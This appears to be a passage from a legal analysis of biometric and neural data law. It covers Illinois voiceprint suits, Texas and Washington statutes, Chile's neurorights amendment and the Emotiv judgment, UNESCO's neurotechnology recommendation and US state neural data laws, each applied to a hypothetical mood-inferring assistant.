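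On this reading, a shop could probably use a camera to count smiles among anonymous customers without their consent if the measurements could not identify the customers. A company whose users have accounts is in a weaker position, because courts ask whether it could identify a person from the data, even if it never does.

*Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, in the Northern District of California, applies that test to voices. Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, had dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made calls through Messenger. In January 2025, Judge Susan Illston ordered Meta to disclose what its technology could do with voices, including technology it had not set up for Illinois users. Meta later asked the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing that it held only recordings, had never used them to identify Delgado and had never asked her to enrol her voice.

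Illston refused, as Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* reports. The evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and probabilistic matching was enough for a trial. She did not decide whether Meta had broken the law, and she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. In July 2026 she also denied Meta an immediate appeal, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

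A test based on what a company could do will cover more companies as speaker recognition gets cheaper. Read literally, it might make any archive of customer calls count as a store of voiceprints, although the act lists voiceprints and not recordings. Higher courts will probably have to decide where the limit is, which Illston left open.

Suits over AI meeting assistants fit the act more easily, because these products are designed to tell speakers apart. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, the plaintiff attended an online meeting hosted by an Illinois nonprofit that had enabled the Fireflies assistant. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026), she alleges that she never created an account, accepted the terms of service or gave written consent. Her complaint cites the product's "speaker recognition" feature as evidence that it creates and keeps voiceprints,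 according to the National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers* (2026). Microsoft faces similar allegations over Teams, summarised in ClassAction.org's *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Microsoft Teams Unlawfully Captures and Stores Users’ Biometric Information*. If *Zellmer* is right that the act protects strangers, the lack of an account helps Cruz, since she cannot have agreed to anything.

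### Data that stay on the user's device

A company can avoid the act by never taking control of the data. Samsung's photo gallery app measures the faces in a user's pictures and groups pictures of the same person. Users sued, complaining that they could not switch this off. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (published by FindLaw), the Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung on 7 August 2026. It held that collecting or possessing data under the act means controlling them, and that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that face templates ever left their phones. The judges compared the app to a camera lucida, an optical device that helps an artist trace a likeness, because the device's manufacturer does not collect the portraits that customers draw with it.

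The trial judge had also ruled that Samsung's app could recognise faces but not identify individuals (Bloomberg Law, *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition*, 2024). The Seventh Circuit did not decide that point, so it has yet to say whether it agrees with *Zellmer*.

As with Amazon's Halo wearable, keeping the data on the device would not prevent emotion recognition. A phone could analyse its owner's voice, store the voiceprint locally and send the company only the word "anxious". The company would then not control any identifier, and the word is probably not biometric information.

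### The business objection and the record in Texas

Illinois companies have long complained that the damages are unrelated to any harm. In the National Association of Manufacturers' brief asking the court to reconsider, *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), trade groups warned that counting every scan as a separate violation could cost their members millions or even billions of dollars. An employer could have gone bankrupt for installing a fingerprint time clock that had never leaked any data.

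That was a strong objection to damages per scan, and the legislature largely accepted it. It is weaker against one payment per person, especially because an employer can comply by giving notice, getting a signed form and publishing a policy. Very large companies still face enormous claims. Young (2026) reported in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that Apple is defending a suit worth up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. The Samsung ruling, which came four days after Young's report, may help Apple if its scans also stayed on customers' phones.

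Supporters of private lawsuits reply that companies largely ignore privacy laws that only officials can enforce, and Texas gives them some evidence. Its Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act has been in force since 2009 and covers essentially the same identifiers as the Illinois act. A company must inform people and get their consent, though not in writing, and must normally destroy the data within a year after the purpose for collecting them ends. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. Yet the attorney general didn't bring the first suit under the act until 2022, against Meta over Facebook's face recognition. By then the Illinois users had already won their settlement.

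When Texas did sue, it obtained more money than the Illinois users had. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion in 2024, then the largest privacy settlement any single state had won, according to Loevy & Loevy. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2025, although that deal also covered location tracking and private browsing. An attorney general with enough staff and political will can put pressure on a large company, but can pursue only a few cases, and one over a voiceprint from a single nonprofit's online meeting is unlikely to be among them. The money also goes to the state, not to the people whose faces or voices the company recorded.

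Texas narrowed its law in 2026. Developers may now use biometric identifiers to build and train AI systems without following the law's rules, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A developer of emotion recognition software could probably rely on this exception.

### Washington's protection of inferred health data

Washington's legislature passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Legislators worried that period-tracking apps and location records could expose people who sought abortions. They therefore defined "consumer health data" by what the data reveal, as personal information that can be linked to a consumer and identifies the consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health.

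The definition expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that calculates a "pregnancy prediction score" from shopping, which is health data even if the purchases themselves are ordinary data. The act also covers more biometric data than Illinois's act does, including voice recordings from which a company could extract an identifying template and typing rhythms that identify someone.

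A company needs consent to collect or use health data unless doing so is necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Accepting general terms of service does not count as consent. The company needs separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation, valid for one year, to sell them.

The act has two large gaps. It does not protect people acting as employees, and it lets consumers sue only under Washington's general consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their business or property. Distress alone is not enough, so someone in the position of the boy in *Rosenbach* would probably have no claim for damages.

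### The example assistant under the three laws

The table shows how each law would probably apply to the assistant's two uses if the company keeps a voiceprint on its own servers to tell the user apart from other people.

| Law | The offer at home | The report at work |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The company needs a written release for the voiceprint. The act does not restrict the mood note or the offer. | The employer can require workers to sign the release. The act does not restrict the stress score. |
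| Texas | The company needs consent for the voiceprint, but the user cannot sue. | The same rule applies. |
| Washington | The company needs specific consent if the mood note reveals mental health. | The act does not protect people acting as employees. |

In Illinois, the written notice must state the specific purpose of the voiceprint. If the company also analyses the voiceprint for mood, it should have to disclose that, and some users would refuse to sign. But once a user has signed, the act doesn't limit what the company may conclude from her voice or when it may act on the conclusion. If a user argued that the subscription offer violates the ban on profiting from identifiers, the company would probably answer that it profits from knowing her mood and neither sells nor trades the voiceprint itself.

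The camera glasses are riskier for the company. If they send faceprints of passers-by to its servers, the company would need a release from each person scanned in Illinois, which is hardly practical on a busy street. It could avoid this by keeping the faceprints on the user's phone, as Samsung did, or by not recognising faces at all. The wristband falls outside the Illinois and Texas lists of biometric identifiers because muscle activity is not a scan of hand geometry. Some other states have separate neural data laws, which would determine whether the wristband's data counts as neural data.

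Protection is weakest for the report at work. The stress score carries the worker's name, but the name comes from her account, so the score itself does not identify her as the Illinois act requires. She can sue if her employer collected her voiceprint without the required release, and she can recover some damages without proving harm. But she cannot use the act to keep the score from her manager, the kind of problem that California's workplace law addresses more directly.

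Without the sensors, the assistant would fall outside the Illinois and Texas laws, because typed messages contain no listed identifier. Washington's act could still apply, but only if the assistant's conclusion concerns health. A note that the user shows signs of depression almost certainly qualifies, but one that her mood is lowest late on Sundays is harder to classify. The company would surely argue that a bad evening is not a health condition. If a court disagreed, it would probably find that the company needed her consent, since she can use the assistant without sales offers timed to her mood. The price of the subscription could also be the financial injury she must prove to sue.

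## Neurorights: Chile's constitution, the Emotiv judgment and UNESCO's recommendation

The Illinois, Texas and Washington laws regulate companies that hold particular records about people. Since 2017, some neuroscientists and ethicists have wanted constitutions and treaties to include broader human rights protecting the mind and brain, which they call neurorights. A constitutional right is harder to repeal than a statute, and judges can apply it to products that no legislator foresaw. But it is also vaguer. The Illinois act lists the identifiers it covers and sets damages for each violation, whereas a court applying a right to mental privacy would have to decide what counts as mental and what a company must do to protect it.

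### The proposals of 2017

The idea of neurorights grew out of cognitive liberty, which Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire developed in the early 2000s. Sententia defined cognitive liberty as a fundamental right to control one's own consciousness and thought processes, as Marcello Ienca recounts in *On Neurorights* (2021). The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz later described it as the right to use neurotechnology to change one's own mental states and the right not to be forced to.

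In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) kept only the freedom to refuse and added three more rights.

| Right | What it would protect |
|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | The freedom to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology |
| Mental privacy | Brain information that a device records, and the brain activity it comes from |
| Mental integrity | The brain's signals, against unauthorised manipulation that causes harm |
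| Psychological continuity | A person's identity and habitual thoughts and preferences, against alteration without consent |

The case for mental privacy starts from a weakness in ordinary privacy rules, which are based on the assumption that people can choose what to disclose. A person can refuse to answer a question but cannot easily hold back a brain signal, and a headset may record signals its wearer is unaware of. Ienca and Andorno therefore want the right to mental privacy to cover data outside a person's conscious control, as well as the brain activity itself. The same argument applies to people's pupils and tremors in their voice, over which they also have little control, but the proposed right covers only brain information from a neurodevice.

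Mental integrity has a much narrower definition. An action threatens it only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. A hacker who injured a patient by reprogramming their brain implant would meet all three conditions, but a chatbot that talked the patient into despair would fail the first because its words reach the brain through the eyes or ears.

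The right to psychological continuity can be violated without harm. Ienca and Andorno cite a study of patients with implanted brain stimulators, more than half of whom said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. They would also use the right against advertising that works below the level of awareness, such as the stimuli lasting less than 30 milliseconds tested by the marketing company Neurofocus.

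Ienca and Andorno leave open whether the rights to mental privacy, integrity and continuity should have exceptions, and they think the public should debate where to draw the line. A brain scan that revealed a suspect's memories could amount to forced self-incrimination, even though a painless scan under a court warrant might seem no worse than the compulsory DNA tests that many countries allow.

The other proposal came from the Morningside Group, whose neuroscientists, engineers, clinicians and ethicists met at Columbia University in May 2017. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering and colleagues, 2017) sets out the group's four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation of human abilities, and bias. It argues for a right to keep neural data private and for treaties to protect identity (bodily and mental integrity) and agency (the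 ability to choose one's actions).

Their practical proposals went further than most consent rules. Under them, a company could share a person's neural data only if that person had opted in, knowing who would use the data, for what purpose and for how long. Governments would also strictly regulate the sale of neural data, perhaps along the lines of the US ban on selling human organs. Yuste and Goering wanted protections beyond consent because neural data from willing users, combined with internet searches and fitness records, could support "good enough" conclusions about people who had refused to share anything.

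The Neurorights Foundation, which the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste founded, now promotes five rights. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists them as mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from bias. A right of fair access could require a government to provide technology as well as restrict it, so the list is much more ambitious than Ienca and Andorno's.

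### Chile's amendment and the unfinished bill

On 14 October 2021, Chile promulgated Law 21.383, which added a paragraph to the article of its constitution that guarantees the right to life and to physical and psychological integrity. Under the new paragraph, scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their life and integrity. Legislation must set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using technology on people, and must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

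The paragraph uses none of the terms that the 2017 proposals introduced, but López Silva and Madrid (2022) connect it to the neurorights movement, and the paragraph's sponsors shared the movement's concerns. The paragraph mostly instructs the legislature to write rules.

Legislators had introduced a separate neuroprotection bill for that purpose in 2020. *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021) describes the bill's definitions, prohibitions and proposed limits on consent. An early version applied Chile's rules on organ transplants to neural data, much as Yuste and Goering had suggested. The bill was still pending in 2026, according to Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026). Chile's constitution has therefore required special protection for brain activity for five years without a statute specifying what a headset company must do.

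A general data protection law could fill some of the gap, since it creates an agency to enforce it. The law was due to take effect in December 2026, but in October a Senate committee unanimously backed a bill to postpone it until December 2027, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). By the time CNN Chile published *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026), the proposed date had moved to October 2027.

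### Girardi v. Emotiv

The first test of the amendment came from Guido Girardi, the former senator who had proposed it. He ordered an Insight headset from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and received it in March 2022. The Insight is a wireless headband with EEG sensors. Emotiv sells it for self-tracking and field research and does not market it as a medical device.

To use the headset, Girardi opened an account in Emotiv's cloud and installed its software, accepting the company's terms each time. He chose the free licence. According to his complaint, which the Corte Suprema de Chile (2023) summarised in its judgment, he then learned that Emotiv had stored all his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them under the free licence. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed an account.

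Girardi brought an action for constitutional protection, which in Chile can be used against private companies. He wanted Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users, to stop selling the Insight in Chile until it did, and to delete his data. He invoked his rights to integrity, privacy, property and freedom of conscience.

Emotiv answered that the plaintiff had expressly consented to the processing of his brain data and had never asked to withdraw that consent, though he could have done so at any time. It described the dangers he listed, such as hacking and re-identification, as hypothetical risks that any online service faces. It also said that the data used for research were fully anonymised and stored apart from users' personal details, and so had become statistics, which Chile's data protection law does not cover.

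The court of appeals in Santiago rejected Girardi's claim in May 2023. On 9 August the Supreme Court reversed that decision, and it gave three main reasons:

- **Consent to research.** A Chilean law on research with human subjects requires prior, express and informed consent. Emotiv could not avoid this by anonymising the data afterwards. Nor could it infer consent to research from the terms that a customer accepts when buying a device. The customer has to agree specifically, knowing the purpose of the research.
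- **Review before sale.** Brain activity used to be entirely private, and only doctors dealt with it. The court held that the authorities must examine a technology that records it before anyone sells or uses it in Chile.
- **Missing paperwork.** The customs service reported that the Insight needed a particular import certificate, and it could find none.

The court concluded that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy by selling the Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. It did not find that Emotiv had violated his freedom of conscience or his right to property.

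The court ordered less than Girardi had requested. Emotiv had to delete the data from his use of the Insight, and the health and customs authorities had to evaluate the device and take whatever steps the law required. The court did not order Emotiv to change its privacy policy, suspend sales or delete anyone else's data.

### How much the amendment contributed

Most of the ruling's reasoning rests on law older than the 2021 amendment. The rights to psychological integrity and privacy were in the constitution well before 2021. The consent rule comes from an ordinary statute on medical and scientific research, and the certificate is a matter of customs law. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that the ruling was based on the amendment, and Yuste told it that the decision was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence". However, Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN) published a summary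 of the case, *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), that explains the judgment without mentioning the amendment.

Girardi could probably have had his data deleted under the older rules. Emotiv said users could withdraw consent, and the court's objection to research without consent would apply equally to blood samples.

The amendment probably mattered most to the court's demand for a review before sale. Chile's public health institute and its health ministry had both told the courts that the Insight needed no authorisation, so existing regulation gave the judges little basis for that demand. They called the amendment a direct mandate of protection and stressed how new the technology was. The judgment is unusual because it faulted Emotiv for failing to obtain an evaluation that the responsible agency did not require. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses it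 as a case about how far courts should defer to such agencies.

The review had little practical effect. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the Insight fell outside the ordinary rules for medical devices, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. The court could order the authority to examine the headset, but without the neuroprotection bill the authority had no brain data standards to apply.

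The judgment's rule on research is the part most likely to affect other companies. Many technology companies reserve the right, in their general terms of service, to use customers' data for research or product development. In Chile, a company that does this with brain recordings now has reason to ask for separate consent. The judgment concerns scientific research, so it is uncertain how far the courts would extend the rule to training a commercial AI model.

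### What 30 companies allow themselves to do

Emotiv argued that Girardi had agreed to its terms, so it matters what such terms usually contain. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), written for the Neurorights Foundation, assessed the privacy practices of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers by comparing their published policies and user agreements with general privacy standards.

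Twenty-nine of the 30 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits, as The Digital Speaker's *Mind Your Data* also reports. Popular Science's figures on data sharing and withdrawal of consent come from the same review. The Digital Speaker reports that 12 companies let users both withdraw consent and have their data deleted.

A policy shows what a company has reserved the right to do. Lawyers often draft broad permissions that their clients never use, so the review cannot establish how many companies actually sold or shared brain data. The reviewers also had a stake in the result, since Yuste chairs the foundation and Jared Genser is its outside general counsel, but anyone could check the policies themselves. The policies show that seven years after Yuste and Goering proposed opt-in consent as the default, few companies had voluntarily adopted anything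 like it. Lawmakers in several US states have since passed statutes that address the foundation's concerns.

### UNESCO's recommendation

The 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025 at a conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, and it took effect on 12 November (Smedley, 2025). It is non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies (UN News, *Mind over machine*, 2025), so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

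UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology could still influence binding law. In Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, lawyers at the firm Covington note that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU AI Act, and that regulators might cite the new one when they enforce existing privacy laws. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether governments will act on it.

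The Recommendation covers a much wider range of data than Chile's amendment. A brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions describes neural data as data about the structure, activity or function of the nervous system. EEG recordings are the standard example. The Recommendation also covers indirect neural data and non-neural data if someone can use them to infer a mental state such as an emotion. The brochure gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples. The Recommendation includes them because they raise similar ethical and human rights issues. This reasoning is close to Victory's argument that a combination of ordinary bodily signals can reveal as much as a brain recording.

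The provisions on work apply to both kinds of data. According to the brochure, governments should ensure that:

- employers introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them, and only to promote their health, well-being, privacy and safety;
- each worker opts in individually and can opt out at any time;
- employers do not collect or use the data for purposes that workers have not agreed to, or outside the workplace and working hours;
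- employers do not pass the data outside the business and its agents without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis.

The brochure acknowledges that safety monitoring could protect truck drivers and machine operators by detecting fatigue, but warns that workers may feel pressure to take part and that employers may discriminate against those who refuse. Joint decisions with worker representatives are probably a stronger safeguard than an individual right to opt out, because a union can refuse a system for everyone and no worker has to stand out by refusing alone.

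In the Recommendation, UNESCO favours medical and therapeutic uses of neurotechnology for children, and other uses with a sound scientific justification, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. It advises against healthy children using neurotechnology to improve their performance. It also urges governments to protect young people from compulsive use of games that respond to brain signals, and to ban some kinds of marketing that use children's neural data.

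Marketing rules for adults combine bans and restrictions. Inside Privacy reports that governments should prohibit marketing during sleep and the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next. They should also restrict the use of neural data for nudging and set specific rules for neuromarketing, in which companies measure how the brain responds to advertisements. The brochure adds that governments should address closed-loop environments, in which a system measures a person's state, changes what the person experiences and then measures the effect, so it can learn what works on that individual.

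The marketing provisions may cover less data than the work provisions. Inside Privacy describes the ban on manipulative recommendations and the limit on nudging as applying to neural data. A recommender system that inferred a user's mood from heart rate or typing instead might fall outside both. A government could easily close that gap by applying the Recommendation's broad definition.

### Whether new rights are needed

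International law already protects privacy and freedom of thought. *Cognitive frontiers*, an article on the governance of neurotechnology, cites Articles 17 and 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined. Critics of neurorights think that courts and legislators should develop these existing protections instead of adding new ones.

Bublitz, the best-known critic of the Neurorights Foundation's proposals, supports protecting the mind and did much to develop the idea of cognitive liberty. In *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022), he argued that the proposals should not become law and that lobbying for them should stop. He criticised them for "neuroexceptionalism", the assumption that anything involving the brain needs its own rules. He also thought they encouraged rights inflation, in which people call everything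 desirable a human right until the term carries little weight. The foundation's proposed right to free will is easy to criticise because a court would have to define free will before enforcing it.

A new right to mental privacy could also weaken the existing right to freedom of thought. Ienca and Andorno note that international law recognises no exceptions to freedom of thought, but they are prepared to consider exceptions to mental privacy. Suppose police want to scan a suspect's brain for memories of a crime. If a judge treats this as a matter of mental privacy, the police may win by showing that the crime was serious, whereas no justification would be enough if the judge treated it as a matter of freedom of thought. However, courts have seldom had to decide what freedom of thought forbids, and a judge might well find that it does not cover a scan that does not interfere with the suspect's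 beliefs.

Some organisations agree with the critics for practical reasons. Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) recommends working first with existing privacy and consumer protection rules and with standards for open technology. It notes that UNESCO's Recommendation also calls on countries to apply their existing laws. A draft document from the Council of Europe describes the council's data protection treaty, Convention 108, as a robust foundation for protecting privacy, but also states that human rights frameworks need to be re-examined in light of neural data.

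The Neurorights Foundation replies that the drafters of today's human rights treaties did not foresee neurotechnology. This argument is weak by itself, because they did not foresee smartphones either, and courts still apply the right to privacy to those devices.

Ienca and Andorno have better answers. They accept that a proposed right should pass strict tests, such as protecting something very important from a serious threat, adding to existing law and being precise enough to create definite duties. They think their four rights pass. They also cite genetics, where a 1997 UNESCO declaration on the human genome recognised a right not to know one's own genetic information, which no older right clearly contained, and other rules adapted the existing rights to privacy and equal treatment. They think neurotechnology needs the same combination of new and adapted rights.

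Their strongest argument is that privacy law mostly protects information that already exists outside a person, such as a letter or a medical file, whereas the information in a brain recording is hard to separate from the activity that produces it. Protection therefore has to begin before anyone makes a record. But they concede that existing privacy rules could in principle cover data decoded from a brain, and that interrogation and lie detectors threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners did, though less effectively. This leaves a case for interpreting the right to privacy broadly, and possibly for a new right against direct interference with the brain, where older rights offer less protection. *Neurorights*, a 2026 comparison of legal reforms in the global south, reports a similar middle position in the literature, that neurorights are best understood as existing human rights in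 a new form.

Chile's experience partly supports both sides. The Supreme Court based most of its judgment on older law, as the critics would predict. But the court of appeals had rejected Girardi's claim under the same older law, and the amendment may have persuaded the higher court to take brain data more seriously. The amendment was already in force when the court of appeals ruled against him, however, so a constitutional text does not settle such cases by itself.

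### The example assistant under neurorights

In the offer at home, Ienca and Andorno's right to mental privacy would cover the wristband's data only if signals travelling from the brain to the hand count as brain information. It would not cover the chat or the speech recordings. However bad the offer makes the user feel, it cannot violate mental integrity as they define it, because it does not directly manipulate neural signals.

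An objection is more likely to rest on the right to psychological continuity. The user sees the offer but doesn't know why it arrives on Sunday night, so it somewhat resembles the subliminal advertising that Ienca and Andorno describe. But one such offer hardly changes who a person is. The argument would be more convincing against an assistant that had spent a year learning which moods made its user agree to things and had gradually changed her habits.

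A user in Chile could sue the company directly, as Girardi did. She could claim that the wristband's output is information from brain activity, citing Kaifosh and Reardon's statement that muscle signals carry information about the central nervous system's commands. If the company also used her recordings for scientific research, she could rely on the rule requiring her specific consent. The mood note would be harder to challenge under the amendment, because everything a person says or types comes from brain activity in a loose sense, and a reading broad enough to cover the note would also cover every email. A court would more likely apply the ordinary right to privacy, which protects the note whether or not a sensor was involved.

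UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to describing what the assistant does. The offer is part of a closed loop if the assistant checks whether the user accepts and uses the result to time later offers. Because the mood note draws partly on wristband data, a national law based on the Recommendation might forbid using the note for manipulation. The company could respond by excluding the wristband data and inferring the user's mood from her messages and voice.

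If the employer requires staff to wear the wristband, the report at work involves coercion, and cognitive liberty in Ienca and Andorno's sense would let a worker refuse. This right would help her less if the employer dropped the wristband and scored her typed messages, because she would have no neurotechnology to refuse. The Recommendation's provisions on work would protect her more broadly. The employer would need her agreement and that of workers' representatives to introduce the stress score, and could not collect data from the assistant in the evening.

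These provisions might even cover the text-only version, since someone can infer the worker's mental state from her messages. But the brochure's examples are all bodily measurements, and an employer would argue that the Recommendation concerns neurotechnology and that a program for reading messages is not neurotechnology. Even if the employer were wrong, the worker could not enforce the Recommendation's terms until a national law adopted them.

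## US state laws on neural data

Several US state legislatures have written neural data into laws that an attorney general can enforce, whereas UNESCO's Recommendation is not binding and Chile has not yet passed the statute that its constitution calls for. Colorado was first. Its bill passed the state House in 2024 by 61 votes to 1 and the Senate by 34 to 0 (Collins, 2026, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*). California followed within months, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025.

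Each of these four states added neural data to a privacy law it already had, rather than creating a new right to mental privacy. This is a quick way to legislate, but it makes a company's duties depend mainly on what the older law required. Two states with similar definitions of neural data can therefore protect the same brain recording very differently.

### How the four laws compare

The table follows Victory on the definitions and Spivack and Victory on the companies' duties.

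| | Colorado (HB 24-1058) | California (SB 1223) | Montana (SB 163) | Connecticut (SB 1295) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Information from measuring nervous system activity that a device can process | Information from measuring nervous system activity | Information that neurotechnology captures, that comes from measuring nervous system activity, or that relates to the activity of neurons or glial cells | Any information from measuring central nervous system activity |
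| Nervous system | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central only |
| Inferred data | No exclusion | Excludes data inferred from nonneural information | Excludes nonneural information, such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate | No exclusion |
| Identification | The company must use the data, or intend to use them, to identify someone | Not required | Not required | Not required |
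| Consent or opt-out | Opt-in consent | A right to limit use, if the business infers characteristics from the data | Express consent, plus separate consents for disclosure, research, marketing and sale | Consent, with a test of necessity; consent to any sale |
| Who must comply | Organisations that process data on more than 100,000 people a year, or profit from selling data on at least 25,000 | For-profit businesses with revenue above $25 million, that trade data on 100,000 residents or households, or that earn half their revenue from selling data | Organisations that offer genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data | Organisations that control sensitive data, hold data on 35,000 consumers, or sell data |
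| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general and state privacy agency | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 7 August 2024 | 1 January 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 1 July 2026 |

Colorado's definition of neural data is broad, but the law may have little effect on headset companies. The statute treats neural data as a type of biological data, a category that covers only data a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. Headset makers use EEG to estimate things like focus, so Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer products, if any.

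The Record reports that Schroeder, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has spoken with neuroscientists who believe neural data can identify a person as well as a fingerprint can. Colorado's consent rule depends on a company's purpose rather than on what it could do with a recording, which was the test in the Illinois voiceprint cases. A company that never tries to recognise anyone could therefore keep highly identifiable recordings without triggering Colorado's rule.

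Montana has the strictest duties, but they may apply to almost no neurotechnology companies. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls Montana's framework the most extensive of the state laws. Consumers can withdraw consent and have their data destroyed, and companies may not store the data in countries that the US government has sanctioned or classed as foreign adversaries. But the legislature put these rules into its genetic privacy act and kept that act's definition of the organisations it covers, which excludes a headset maker that does not handle genetic data. Victory suspects that lawmakers kept the definition by accident. Montana's legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so its first routine chance to change it is in 2027.

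California does not require companies to ask consumers before using their neural data, but it gives consumers a right to limit that use. What the right covers depends mainly on what an average buyer of the product would expect. People buy a focus headband to get a focus score, so the right would not stop the company from calculating one, but it could stop the company from using the score to choose advertisements.

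Connecticut's law seems to allow processing only if it is reasonably necessary for its purpose and the person has consented. Spivack and Victory instead summarise the law as requiring consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary, which would let a company skip consent for a headband's main function. Under that reading, consent would rarely be required. Vermont has since passed a law that closely resembles Connecticut's, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) describes the matching clause as requiring both consent and necessity.

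For new companies, the size thresholds matter as much as the definitions. A headband start-up that has 4,000 users in each state, earns $5 million a year and sells no data would be too small for the Colorado and California laws. Connecticut's law would still apply, because it covers companies that control any amount of sensitive data. That rule makes sense for brain recordings, because a young company with no security staff may be the least safe place to keep them.

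### One attention score from three devices

The definitions are easiest to test on products that produce the same inference from different data. Suppose an EEG headband, an EMG wristband and a camera that tracks gaze and pupils each indicate that a user stopped paying attention at 3 p.m.

| Are these neural data? | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG headband | Yes, but the law applies only if the company uses them to identify people | Yes | Yes, but the maker probably need not comply | Yes |
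| EMG wristband | Arguable, with the same limit | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| Eye camera | Probably not | No | No | No |

The score the headband calculates probably counts as neural data, along with the raw recording. California's law excludes only inferences from nonneural information, and Connecticut's phrase "any information" is broad enough to include a score.

The wristband is harder to classify because muscles are not part of the nervous system. In California, the text of the statute supports either side. The wristband's maker could argue that the law's exclusion applies because the device measures muscles and only infers what the nerves are doing. A user could reply that a motor nerve triggers each burst of muscle activity, so the electrodes measure the nerve's output almost directly. Kaifosh and Reardon's description of the signal as information about the brain's commands would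 help that user.

Montana's law is ambiguous about the wristband. It classes a device that interprets the response of the peripheral nervous system as neurotechnology, and it covers information that neurotechnology captures. But it excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity and gives motor activity as an example. A specific exclusion usually prevails over a general definition, so the maker would probably win a dispute over whether the law applies. In Connecticut, a user might argue that commands to the hand begin in the central nervous system. Victory notes that the central and peripheral nervous systems are so interlinked that separating their data completely may be impossible. But the wristband measures the commands only after they have left the spinal cord.

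The camera does not measure the nervous system. Montana explicitly excludes pupil dilation, and California excludes an attention score that a company infers from images. Colorado and Connecticut have no such exclusion, but their definitions require a measurement of the nervous system. If the camera also recognised the user's iris, rules on biometric data might apply to the recognition, but the attention score would still not be neural data.

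A company can therefore avoid the duties attached to neural data by using a camera to produce attention scores. ThePrint's *Why neurotechnology is raising data privacy concerns* (2026) describes large technology companies building products that combine sensors, and argues that these products blur the line between neural and non-neural data. If software calculates one score from brain signals and eye movements, California's definition does not specify how much of the score must come from the brain for it to count as neural data.

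### What became of the 2026 bills

In the first six weeks of 2026, legislators in six states introduced nine neural data bills, according to a survey by the law firm Cooley (2026). One was California's AB 1883, on workplace monitoring. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) found that different bills placed neural data under health, biometric, genetic, employment and data broker law.

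Vermont's H.814 was originally one of the most ambitious state bills on neural data. It would have banned using a brain-computer interface to bypass a person's conscious decisions without specific written consent, required companies to delete neural data when a user withdrew consent, and let individuals sue.

The version that the governor signed on 18 May 2026 has none of these provisions. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". The last closely resembles Ienca and Andorno's right to psychological continuity. The act defines none of its terms and puts no duties on companies. A state advisory council on AI must recommend definitions and protections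 by 15 January 2027.

Vermonters will get enforceable protection from a different law, S.71, which the governor signed on 16 June. It is a general privacy act that lists neural data as sensitive, so companies must get opt-in consent to process them and assess the risks. It takes effect in January 2028 and covers any company with sensitive data on 3,000 consumers, so the start-up with 4,000 users would have to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature added that it will consider letting individuals sue if the attorney general's office does not get enough money to enforce the act.

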